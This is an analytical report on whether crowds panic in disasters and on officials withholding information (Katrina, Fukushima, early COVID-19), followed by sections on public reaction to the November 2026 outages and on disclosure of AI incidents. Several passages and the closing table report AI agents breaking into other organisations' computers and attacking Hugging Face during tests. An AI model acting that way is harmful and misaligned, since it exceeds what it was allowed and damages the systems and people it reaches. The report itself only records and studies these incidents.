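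The Israeli questionnaire also did not define "panic". A paramedic who uses the word to mean that people are frightened and run is right to call it common. Drury and colleagues had reduced this problem in their 2013 survey of 448 people in Britain by splitting the belief in panic into separate statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

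| Average agreement, 1 to 7 | Police | Civilian safety professionals | Football stewards | General public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds panic in emergencies | 4.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Emotions and rumours spread through crowds | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| People in crowds act selfishly | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Authorities need to use coercion | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
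| Authorities should restrict information | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Police officers and safety professionals were neutral on whether crowds panic. Every group thought that fear and rumour spread, but only the general public clearly agreed that people act selfishly, the belief closest to the strict definition of panic. British police seem to expect crowds to be frightened and easily led, but they don't seem to expect parents to abandon their children. Drury and colleagues think police may have been more sceptical than stewards because stewards have little professional training. The Israeli results don't fit that explanation well.

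Respondents who believed more strongly in mass panic were less opposed to restricting information. The correlation was 0.43, so belief in panic accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers. Belief in civil disorder was slightly more strongly correlated with support for coercion, at 0.48. This is the most direct evidence that the myths shape policy, but it has two weaknesses. Every group still opposed restricting information on average, the police most of all. One of the questions on coercion also stated that crowds tend to panic, so anyone who believed this was more likely to agree with the whole sentence.

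A questionnaire also can't show what someone would do in an emergency. An officer who opposes secrecy in a classroom may still withhold information during a fire. The people who made the decisions in New Orleans, Tokyo and Washington were mostly mayors, ministers, company executives and a president, and these surveys didn't cover people in those positions.

### What "elite panic" means

Clarke and Chess (2008) observed in *Elites and Panic* that writers almost always attribute panic to the public, and proposed that elites may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves.

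Some managers announce a fire to their staff in code, such as a call for "Inspector Sands", because they fear customers would panic if they understood. Officials cause panic if their silence or contradictory statements set off the flight they wanted to prevent, though clear cases are hard to find because panic flight is so rare. The federal officials who recommended an evacuation at Three Mile Island based on one unchecked reading might count as elites who panicked. Clarke and Chess drew many of their examples from their research on the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001, and they called their argument "evocative, not definitive".

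Kathleen Tierney, another American disaster sociologist, describes elite panic as fear of social disorder; fear of the poor, minorities and immigrants; an obsession with looting and property crime; a willingness to use deadly force; and action based on rumour. Her list doesn't include withholding information, so it fits a city under armed guard much better than a ministry that keeps a radiation map secret, although writers apply the term to both.

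These researchers also use "panic" more loosely here than when they write about the public. A governor who sends in troops because of a rumour has not fled or abandoned anyone, so he has not panicked by the strict definition that disaster researchers apply to evacuees. The examples usually show officials who fear panic or disorder and overreact.

The writer Rebecca Solnit popularized the term "elite panic." In an interview that Schneier reposted on his security blog as *Elite Panic*, she says elites tend to believe that people are selfish and essentially monstrous. In the British survey, though, members of the general public believed this more than police officers did. Officials may differ from other people more in their power to act on such beliefs than in the beliefs themselves, since an ordinary person who expects a stampede cannot delay a siren or deploy troops.

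Tierney (2003), in *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests*, explains the myth's survival despite so much contrary research by pointing to the institutions it serves. After the attacks of September 2001, the defence and intelligence establishment, the information technology industry and security think tanks all wanted a larger role in managing crises. Belief in a fragile public helped their case because it implied that experts should do the planning, and these organisations could supply the experts. They may still have held the belief sincerely, since Tierney also says that they generally did not know the research. Officials' public statements don't always reveal what they believe, either. Scientific American suggests that emergency managers who know that looting is uncommon may still denounce it to reassure the public.

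### New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

The levees around New Orleans failed on 29 August 2005, and water covered about four-fifths of the city. Tens of thousands of people took shelter in the Superdome stadium and the convention centre. On the evening of 31 August, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered about 1,500 police officers to switch from search and rescue to dealing with looters. Governor Kathleen Blanco warned that National Guard soldiers fresh from Iraq knew how to shoot and kill, and that she expected them to do so if necessary.

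A few days later Nagin said on *The Oprah Winfrey Show* that hooligans were killing and raping people in the Superdome. Reporters from the *Times-Picayune*, the city's newspaper, checked such stories in late September. A National Guard officer told them that a federal doctor had arrived at the stadium with a refrigerated lorry, expecting 200 bodies, and found six. Four of the dead had died of natural causes, one of an overdose and one apparently by suicide. The district attorney knew of four murders in the whole city in the week after the storm, about as many as in a normal week.

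There is no record that fear of panic drove officials' decisions in New Orleans. Nagin moved the police because of looting, some of which was real, and he said so openly. Telephones and police radios had mostly failed, so he and his police chief depended on the same rumours as everybody else, and they announced a largely false danger rather than hiding one.

The nearest thing to a withheld warning was that Nagin did not make evacuation mandatory until Sunday morning, less than a day before the hurricane arrived. The *Times-Picayune* reported on Saturday that he was hesitating because the city might be liable for the losses of hotels and other businesses it forced to close.

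Researchers find it hard to measure the harm caused by the emphasis on security. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* cites critics who say the coercive response led to many more deaths, but nobody has a reliable count. Many of the victims drowned on the first day, before Nagin gave his order, and the Coast Guard and state wildlife agents kept rescuing people after the police had left. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2006 that exaggerated reports of violence, which the city's leaders had endorsed, delayed relief by scaring away lorry and bus drivers.

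Alkalai Tavori and colleagues describe a related problem, in which supplies wait until guards are free to escort them. Suppose 60 lorries could each deliver two loads of water a day, but guards can escort only 20 of them. Deliveries fall from 120 loads to 40, even if nobody attacks a lorry.

On 4 September, police officers responding to a radio call about gunfire drove to the Danziger Bridge and shot six unarmed people, killing two. Five former officers pleaded guilty in 2016, one of them for his part in the cover-up. The police probably would not have arrived firing if they had not expected armed gangs, though they are still responsible for the shooting.

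### Radiation forecasts and the word "meltdown" in Japan

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the cores of three reactors melted over the next few days. The Japanese government had a computer system called SPEEDI that predicted where the wind would carry radioactive material. SPEEDI began producing forecasts within hours, but the government published the first map only on 23 March and most of the others in late April and May.

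Meanwhile, thousands of people from the town of Namie, near the plant, had moved north-west to the district of Tsushima, which they thought was safe. On 15 March, wind and rain left some of the heaviest contamination there. According to Alkalai Tavori and colleagues, the government said it had withheld the forecasts because they could provoke panic, and it apologised in May. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, was among those who gave this reason. Withholding the forecasts is the decision in Japan most clearly tied to fear of panic.

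But officials also had a technical reason to hesitate. The instruments that should have measured how much radioactive material was escaping had lost power, so SPEEDI had to assume a nominal amount. Its maps could show the likely direction of the plume but not how large a dose people would receive. The government's inquiry thought the maps would still have helped towns choose when and in which direction to evacuate, but the parliamentary inquiry thought they were too unreliable to guide the first evacuations. Yet on 14 March the education ministry passed the forecasts to the US military through the foreign ministry. If the maps were good enough to help American forces plan, it is hard to see why Namie's mayor should not have had them, with an explanation of what they left out.

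The word "meltdown" was probably avoided for a different reason. On 12 March a spokesman for the nuclear safety agency said that a core might be melting, and the agency soon replaced him. TEPCO, which ran the plant, spoke of "core damage" until May. In 2016 a panel appointed by TEPCO found that the company's president, Masataka Shimizu, had told an executive during a press conference on 14 March not to use the word. The panel presumed that the prime minister's office had pressured Shimizu, but the politicians in charge at the time denied it.

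TEPCO's own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 percent of a core. The company had readings above that level by 14 March 2011, but for five years it said it had no definition to apply. Avoiding blame is a better explanation than fear of panic, which might account for a few days of silence about the word but not for failing to mention the definition until 2016, when nobody was going to flee.

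The government also withheld a worst-case scenario. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, what would happen if workers had to abandon the plant. On 25 March Kondo replied that the government might have to move everyone within 170 kilometres and help people leave from as far away as 250 kilometres, an area that included Tokyo. The public learned of the document around the end of the year. In January 2012 Hosono, by then a minister, said the government had not released it for fear of causing excessive worry when there would have been time to evacuate even in the worst case. Many readers could have taken the document for a forecast unless they were told that it described what could happen if several things went wrong.

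Withholding the forecasts exposed some people to more radiation than necessary, but it seems to have done little physical harm. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no illness among residents that it can attribute directly to the radiation. The damage to trust was probably greater. Residents of Namie who had spent days in Tsushima had good reason to doubt officials who later told them where it was safe to go.

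### The first months of COVID-19

Some of the earliest evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic comes from a nurse in Wuhan, quoted in Greer's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* (2021). She wrote in January 2020 that her hospital's managers had been telephoning the city government and the health commission, and were told that staff still could not wear protective clothing because it might stir up panic. This is one person's account, but she wrote it at the time and had no need to excuse anyone. By 11 February, more than a thousand health workers in Wuhan had confirmed infections. Some would have caught the virus anyway, because protective clothing was scarce and imperfect, but an order not to wear it can only have added to the number.

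Greer also reports that Chinese officials asked the World Health Organization (WHO) in late January for help in informing the public without causing panic. He says the WHO delayed declaring a global emergency by several days, partly out of sensitivity to Beijing's concerns. The WHO's emergency committee had also split over whether the evidence justified a declaration, so fear of panic was at most one reason for the delay.

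President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded call on 7 February that the virus was deadlier than even severe flu. In public he kept comparing it to ordinary flu and said it would disappear. On 19 March he told Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down," and explained that he did not want to create a panic. Woodward made the recordings public in September. Greer quotes Trump as telling Woodward that he did not want to drive the country "into a frenzy," but Trump said this to reporters that September, while defending himself.

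The March recording is better evidence, because Trump was not yet answering critics of those calls. But it came six weeks after the February call and six days after he had declared a national emergency, so he was again explaining past conduct. He had no secret knowledge of how dangerous the virus was, since scientists were already publishing much of what he told Woodward. He withheld his backing as president for what they said, and contradicted it.

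Local politicians did the same. On 2 March Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, encouraged people to go on with their lives and get out on the town. Later that month he said on CNN that officials had been using the information they had and trying to avoid panic. Greer reports that the city's health commissioner argued against a lockdown because fearful messages could do more permanent harm than the disease. In late February Lori Lightfoot, the mayor of Chicago, criticised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) after it told Americans to prepare for severe disruption. She said she did not want to suggest to the public that they had a reason to be fearful. Unlike Trump and de Blasio, she gave this reason when she told people to carry on as normal.

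Any estimate of the harm done by withholding information depends on what people would have done had they known more. Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, modelled the effect of introducing the same measures a week earlier. In their model, just over half of the deaths reported by 3 May would not have occurred by then. But the measures included school closures and stay-at-home orders, so the model cannot show how many lives would have been saved if a president or mayor had only been franker with the public.

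There is some evidence that people would have acted on a frank warning. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson's *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020) used mobile phone data to track visits to American businesses that spring. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7. People started staying away before the orders came, and stayed away more where more people had died. Their fear led them to take a sensible precaution. But they were responding to local deaths, so a politician's warning in February, when hardly any Americans were known to have died, would probably have persuaded fewer people to stay away.

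### Other reasons for silence

Officials keep quiet for many reasons other than fear of panic. They may not know enough to say anything useful, or may fear blame if they turn out to be wrong. Sandman and Lanard point out that the WHO expected criticism in 2003 when it advised travellers to avoid Toronto because of SARS, a respiratory disease, and that Canadian officials did attack it for the harm to tourism. Lawyers may warn that an early statement will expose a city or a company to legal claims. Secrecy can also protect people. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency took chemical plants' accident plans off its website in case terrorists used them, although people living near the plants lost a source of information about their risk.

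Sometimes the law forbids officials from releasing information. In late January 2020, the mayor of Wuhan said on state television that a local government could release information about COVID-19 only with authorisation.

Officials have often had more than one reason to stay silent, and writers can easily pick the one that suits them. Sandman and Lanard say that officials who knew the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 might be coming did not warn the public because they feared panic. Thai newspapers reported that officials also worried a false alarm in the high season would hurt hotels. Clarke and Chess's idea is hard to refute if researchers can look back at any silence and attribute it to fear of panic.

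Officials may claim they feared panic when they had a less flattering reason for silence, just as managers may blame a crowd's panic for their own mistakes. A mayor who stayed silent because he was worried about restaurants or the next election can sound protective by saying he wanted to prevent panic. Greer points out that leaders can also easily take credit for preventing a panic, since panic is so rare.

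| Decision | Reason officials gave | When they gave it | Other motives that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans: move police from rescue work | Looting | At the time | Rumours of violence |
| Japan: hold back radiation forecasts | Panic | About seven weeks later | Doubts about accuracy, fear of blame |
| Japan: avoid the word "meltdown" | Pressure from the prime minister's office, according to the panel | Five years later | Fear of blame |
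| Japan: keep the worst case secret | Excessive worry | About nine months later | Protecting the government's standing |
| Wuhan: forbid protective clothing | Panic, according to a nurse | At the time | Orders from above, scarce supplies |
| Trump: play down the virus | Panic | Six weeks later | The stock market, re-election |
| De Blasio: encourage normal life | Panic | Four weeks later | Uncertainty, cost to businesses |
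| Lightfoot: criticise the CDC's warning | Needless fear | At the time | Cost to businesses |

Officials' motives can also be judged by whom they kept a danger from and for how long. Officials who fear blame have reason to hide a danger from hospitals, local mayors or an inquiry, and to keep it secret after it has passed, whereas officials who fear only panic have no reason to do either. By this test, TEPCO's silence about its manual looks like fear of blame. The radiation forecasts are a mixed case, since the government published them during the accident but did not share them with the towns that needed them most. The test cannot prove a motive, because officials may also fail to tell a mayor out of carelessness.

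When officials say "panic", they may also mean a run on supplies, which is a more reasonable fear and not a disaster myth. In February 2020 the US surgeon general asked the public to stop buying masks because hospitals were running short. The surgeon general also said that masks did not protect the public. That false claim was a poor way to prevent a run, because it made it harder to persuade people to wear masks a few weeks later.

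The most serious objection to openness comes from Fukushima, because leaving can be more dangerous than staying. *Loss of life after evacuation* (Tanigawa et al., 2012) reports that more than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after the first evacuations. Cold, dehydration and existing illnesses probably killed them, and some had spent hours on buses without medical care. Fukushima Prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the strain of the disaster and life as an evacuee, more than the earthquake and tsunami killed there directly.

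If the government had published Kondo's worst case in March and one in thirty people in the Tokyo area had left, more than a million people would have been travelling, some of them old and ill. Roughly 160,000 people evacuated in Fukushima at the peak. Nobody can say whether that many people would have left Tokyo. On 16 March the US government publicly told its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres from the plant, four times the radius of Japan's evacuation zone, and most people in Tokyo stayed. But they did not know that Japan's government was considering what to do if Tokyo had to be evacuated.

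The objection is weaker than it first appears, because the patients died in an evacuation the government ordered, not in a flight caused by too much information. In *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, Michio Murakami and colleagues (2015) estimated that the rushed evacuation of three nursing homes near the plant shortened the lives of residents and staff by about 11,000 days in total. Staying and receiving a radiation dose of 20 millisieverts, roughly what a person gets from natural sources in eight years, would have shortened them by about 1,100 days. A prepared evacuation, with time to arrange vehicles, staff and places to go, would have shortened them by about 27 days. To choose between these options, a nursing home's manager would have needed to know how much radiation was reaching the building and how long the residents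 could safely wait.

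## How the public reacted to AI incidents and outages in 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, several banks and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) all broke down. Many people suspected hackers or AI, and a rumour on social media promised a 90-day blackout. If the public panics as readily as many officials expect, there should have been panic that week. The test was mild, since the power stayed on and few people were in physical danger, but it is the closest so far to showing how a public would behave in an AI crisis.

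### Worry before the outages

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI companies, disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In September current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned.

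Fewer people seem to think a catastrophe is likely. A Politico survey of 2,064 adults in mid-September, summarised in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), found that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20 percent saw a significant risk. In an ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. So roughly a third of Americans treat extinction as a serious prospect, and many others in Quinnipiac's 73 percent may worry about it even though they think it unlikely.

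It is unclear whether the summer's disclosures changed public opinion. In March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (2026). In September the figure was 53 percent, so by this measure the large rise came before the disclosures. But people can become afraid of rogue agents without thinking worse of the chatbot they use at work. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, found growing concern, though by then people had also heard the warnings from Anthropic's staff. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33 percent more about AI agents acting on their own.

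People who were worried mostly wanted rules. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, also found that most wanted AI slowed rather than stopped, partly because they thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

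Some people protested against AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists demonstrations in India, Britain and France, students who booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, vandalism at a research institute in Montreal, and activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. Luccioni and LaCroix describe the public mood as a moral panic, and argue that AI executives encourage the panic because a product that might end civilisation sounds valuable.

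That label fits only if the danger is small, which is disputed, and it fits some fears better than others. Protesters who object to a data centre's use of water and electricity are complaining about something measurable, and Luccioni and LaCroix accept that some of the anxiety is justified. Executives may also have helped spread fear of extinction, but this has not won them much trust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

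### Six days in November

| Date | What failed | Cause that operators or reports gave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams | A months-old bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Air traffic control communications | An upgrade that overloaded old equipment |
| 16 November | Some payments at Chase bank | An internal software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines departures | An equipment problem |
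| 17 November | An NSA network for classified messages | A software patch |

Microsoft's outage lasted just under 24 hours and caused problems in at least 74 countries and territories, according to Hardy (2026) in *Did AI break the internet this month?*. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt since September 2001. The halt affected about a million passengers, according to Phillips (2026) in *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*.

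Reports differ on what the FAA ordered. CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) says the authorities told every plane in the country to land immediately. Hardy describes only a halt to departures, as does Lichtenberg's *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October* (2026). The second version is more likely, because CityNews itself calls the measure a ground stop, which normally holds planes at their departure airports. On 11 September 2001 the authorities did order every plane to land, and anyone who read CityNews' version that Friday had more reason to be frightened.

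The blackout rumour began before the outages. In late September the Pentagon set out a plan for military bases to keep running for at least 90 days if civilian systems failed, and people on TikTok and elsewhere took this as a sign of a coming blackout. In one version, it would start on 17 November. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, manipulated videos showed President Trump announcing it. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found the claim false. But on 17 November the government ran a nationwide test of its emergency alert system, which it has to do at least once every three years, and this added to the confusion.

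Some of the fear had a sound basis. *AI models are propelling rapid growth and revealing vulnerabilities* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that hackers had been using AI to attack faster and on a larger scale, and that the specialists who respond to break-ins could not keep up with the calls. Attackers had recently interfered with internet-connected fridges across Europe. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* mentions breaches at the CIA, the FBI and a Treasury agency. A traveller who wondered whether a cyberattack had stopped her flight had good reason to suspect one, although she was wrong.

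### Whether AI was to blame

On 18 November, Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, and other officials told a congressional hearing that nothing they had found pointed to a coordinated attack or linked one outage to another, according to Al-Aqidi's *America's outages expose a crisis of trust*. The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости*, a Russian-language summary of a report in The Washington Sun, says that bank executives and NSA representatives told members of Congress in private that the failures came from attempts to fix security flaws that AI had found.

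AI models can search millions of lines of code and find flaws that have been there for years. Companies fear that attackers have the same tools or soon will, so they rush to repair many flaws at once. If each repair has a 1 percent chance of breaking something, a company that installs five in a week has about a 5 percent chance of at least one failure. A company that installs 200 has about an 87 percent chance, even if the repairs don't interfere with each other.

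The Washington Sun got this account from three people familiar with the briefings, and the speakers had a reason to favor it. A bank that blames the speed of AI can avoid discussing its old equipment or how well it tests its software. The public explanations only partly agree with the account. A patch caused the NSA's failure, but Microsoft traced its outage to a problem during an earlier capacity upgrade, and the FAA's trouble also began with an upgrade. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones says in Walker (2026), *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, that the incidents had very little in common and that such chains of failure have happened for decades. She compares them to a broken traffic light that jams one crossing and then the surrounding streets.

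Chance may also partly explain the cluster. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes a magazine writer who called it a "lumpy coincidence". Downdetector, a website that collects reports of faults, received nearly six million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. Yet it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical. If major outages strike independently at that typical rate, three or more will occur in about one week in nine. The count treats all major outages alike, though, and a ground stop and a failure at an intelligence agency are much rarer than a website crash.

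None of the failures was an AI incident in the strict sense, since no AI system is known to have directly caused them or acted outside its limits. AI probably contributed to some by finding flaws faster than people could safely repair them. But people had to react before any of this was clear, and many suspected AI, so their behaviour is still some evidence of how the public might react to an AI crisis.

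### What people bought, and when

Newspapers described a panic-buying spree. The most useful figures are in CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters*, which draws on the market research firm Circana, and in Lichtenberg's article. *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026) also reports sales at Survival Frog, an online shop for emergency food and equipment.

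| What | Increase | Period | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-purifying tablets, US | 154% | Four weeks to 1 November | A year earlier |
| Disinfecting wipes, US | 72% | Four weeks to 1 November | A year earlier |
| Moist towelettes, US | 20% | Four weeks to 1 November | A year earlier |
| Costco's US sales without petrol | 8.1% | Four weeks to 1 November | A year earlier |
| Costco's US sales, analysts' estimate | 11–12% | Last week of October and early November | A year earlier |
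| Survival Frog's sales | 450% | 27 October to 16 November | The preceding weeks |
| Google searches for "emergency supplies" | 300% | About a month to mid-November | A year earlier |

The outages cannot have started the buying, because the first four increases came before Microsoft's email failed. Several earlier events may have. On 22 October the British government began a campaign urging households to keep three days' worth of water, food and cash. The European Union gave similar advice, and the Pentagon's plan was already circulating as a blackout warning. October had also been a bad month for cyberattacks. Survival Frog's founder credited the official advice and the Pentagon plan. Nik Modi, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, attributed the rise to the misread plan and to anxiety on social media.

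The outages may have added to the buying. By the night of 15 November, two days after the flights stopped, Costco's website had sold out of 21 of its 26 expensive generator models. That does not show how many machines were sold, and nobody has said how many models are usually out of stock in November. Survival Frog's 450 percent figure covers two weeks before the outages as well as the days after, so it cannot isolate the effect of the outages. The company also benefits from talk of a boom.

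Percentages can make a small change look large. If 5 in every 1,000 households normally buy a pack of water-purifying tablets in a four-week period, a rise of 154 percent means that about 13 do, and the other 987 still buy none. Costco's total sales are a better guide to how many people changed their shopping. If the analysts are right that growth rose from about 8 percent to between 11 and 12, members spent about 3 percent more than they otherwise would have, and some of that may have been for the holidays. Modi called the effect "a modest tailwind for a narrow set of categories". His colleague Steven Shemesh said that Walmart had noticed the extra demand but that it was too small to matter much to the company.

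Nothing in the figures for October 2026 approaches the jump in sales at the start of the pandemic. On 12 March 2020, American sales of toilet paper were 734 percent higher than on the same day a year earlier, although using a single product on a peak day exaggerates the difference.

### Judging the behaviour

People who bought generators did not abandon their families or stop weighing the consequences, so they were not panicking in the strict sense. Their shopping was not obviously unreasonable either, since a family will eventually use extra tins and bottled water, and the British government was telling its citizens to stock up on them. Michael Mills, who studies survivalism at the University of Greenwich, told Lotz that some people were adopting "lightweight versions" of survivalism because they doubted the world was stable.

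A $7,000 generator is harder to justify. If it lasts 14 years, it costs $500 a year. A household that expects one long power cut a decade, with $1,500 lost on spoiled food and a hotel, would save only $150 a year. The purchase makes sense if somebody at home depends on an oxygen machine. It also made sense to buyers who greatly overestimated the chance of a long blackout, as some certainly did because of a false rumour. People who act sensibly on a false belief are mistaken rather than panicking, like the shoppers who ran from imaginary gunfire on Oxford Street.

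Modi's own wording supports this reading. CBS News presented him as seeing signs of panic shopping, but his note called the buying "deliberate accumulation", according to The Straits Times' *‘Doomsday prepping’ spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia* (2026). He warned that a cyberattack on essential services or more urgent government messages could turn it into true panic buying within days.

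Travellers stranded by the ground stop mostly behaved normally. A man from New Jersey interviewed by CityNews had a few beers with his brother after his flight was cancelled, then found a hotel. He also wondered whether somebody had shut down American airspace as an act of war. A medical worker in Chicago said she felt afraid and helpless, and she queued for a hire car to drive home with her colleagues. A teacher who spent four hours on the tarmac in Charlotte said passengers were cordial and talked to one another while the crew handed out water and biscuits. The interviews are weak evidence of solidarity, because they describe small kindnesses among people who were in no danger, and journalists chose whom to quote. They are somewhat better evidence that people can voice alarming thoughts and still behave normally.

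There is little evidence on whether people rushed to withdraw money. Currency in circulation was about 3 percent higher than a year earlier in the week to 11 November, but that week ended before the banks' problems began. Even a later rise would be hard to interpret, because Chase's problem was late payments rather than a shortage of money, and a customer could keep $200 at home in case cards stopped working without having lost faith in the bank. Nearly all customers would also have had less to fear than the big depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, because federal insurance covered their balances.

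The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,623 Americans between 20 and 23 November, after the outages. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports that 65 percent were worried about major cyberattacks, including 27 percent who were very worried. This doesn't show that the outages frightened people, because most were already worried. In the earlier ABC poll, 73 percent had seen a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems. Far more people were very worried than had changed what they bought, judging by Costco's sales. Two-thirds thought outages had become more frequent. This was true for that week, but Downdetector's count of major outages shows no increase for the month.

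### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, predicted a different response to signs of danger. His 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with the smoke-filled room experiment, in which students ignored smoke because the others looked calm. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under the door, since most alarms are false. People leave when it rings, he argued, because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish.

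Yudkowsky argued that nothing will serve this purpose for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Experts will disagree about what each advance means, and even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. So Yudkowsky thought that people who wait until alarm is respectable will wait too long.

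Fear of looking foolish can't explain why widespread concern about AI has not stopped anyone from building more powerful systems. In 2026, nearly three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival, and the results were published, so worried people could know that most others were worried too. Competition better explains why development continued. In that year's CBS News survey, most people thought the United States had to stay ahead of China, and someone who thinks so can want everybody to slow down without wanting to go first, for the same reason that people keep pushing at a blocked door.

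Yudkowsky could fairly answer that being concerned about AI is different from agreeing that dangerous AI is close. The outages did not produce that agreement, since a bug in an email system is not evidence of how soon machines will match people. It would count strongly against his view if an event short of a catastrophe persuaded most experts and governments that the danger was near, and they acted together on it. In November, officials and companies talked mainly about patches and old equipment.

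The stockpiling fits his account of alarms. Americans had heard about cyberattacks for years without buying water tablets in large numbers. Sales rose in the weeks when governments publicly told people to prepare, which made preparing less eccentric. Those weeks also coincided with October's cyberattacks and the blackout rumour, so the official advice is only one possible explanation. If it is the right one, an official announcement can work as an alarm for a power cut, even if nobody can sound one for artificial general intelligence.

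As with other warnings, people's response also depends on what they can do about the danger. A household can buy rice and batteries if it fears a blackout, but if it fears extinction it can vote, write to a politician or join a protest, none of which protects that household in particular. So the gap between what Americans told pollsters about AI and what they bought doesn't show that their concern was insincere.

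### The limits of a mild test

The flights resumed the same day, and Microsoft's email came back within about a day. Nobody had to choose between saving themselves and helping a stranger, as people did at the Bataclan, or compete for an exit. The conditions under which disaster researchers expect panic flight did not exist, so its absence is almost no evidence of how people would behave in a more violent crisis. The episode is more informative about how people respond to alarming news, and the results agree with studies of warnings. Most people carried on, some looked for more information and some took modest precautions.

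A calm response to a small shock is also weak evidence of how people would respond to a larger one, because runs have thresholds. Suppose a shop receives 100 cases of water a week and normally sells 80. If demand rises by 15 percent, it sells 92 and nobody notices. If demand rises by 30 percent, customers want 104, the shelf empties, and the next customer has a reason to buy extra elsewhere. The shoppers in the second case may be no more frightened than those in the first. American shops in November seem to have stayed below the threshold for nearly everything except generators, but the sales figures do not show how close they came to it.

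On 16 November Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, warned that AI agents managing people's money could detect signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits immediately, so a run might unfold in minutes. Such a run could happen without any depositor being afraid or even aware of it.

People could also still check what was happening. Phones, social media and most news sites worked, so a worried traveller could learn within hours that the FAA blamed an upgrade. The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* describes deep distrust of such explanations, and one passenger in San Diego told CityNews that she didn't necessarily believe what the government said, but she could compare several accounts. In an AI crisis that took down phone networks or filled them with convincing forgeries, people would lose their usual means of checking a warning,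 and research on warnings suggests that many would then hesitate or rely on whoever was nearby. The November outages did not test this, and a determined forger could produce far more than the fake videos of Trump.

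## How companies and governments released information about AI incidents

Travellers and bank customers who wanted to check the rumours in November depended largely on what officials and companies told them. How soon an organisation speaks about a failure depends partly on who else can see it. Millions of people knew that Outlook was down because they couldn't read their email, so Microsoft only had to explain why. When an AI agent breaks into somebody's computers during a test, the company running the test may be the only one able to notice, in which case it can choose whom to tell and when.

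### From the event to the announcement

| Incident | When it happened | When the public heard | Who revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| AI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | Three days |
| Nationwide halt to flights | 13 November | 13 November | Aviation authorities | None |
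| Payment problems at Chase | 16 November | 16 November | Customers and the bank | None |
| Classified NSA network fails | 17 November | 17 November | CNN | Less than a day |

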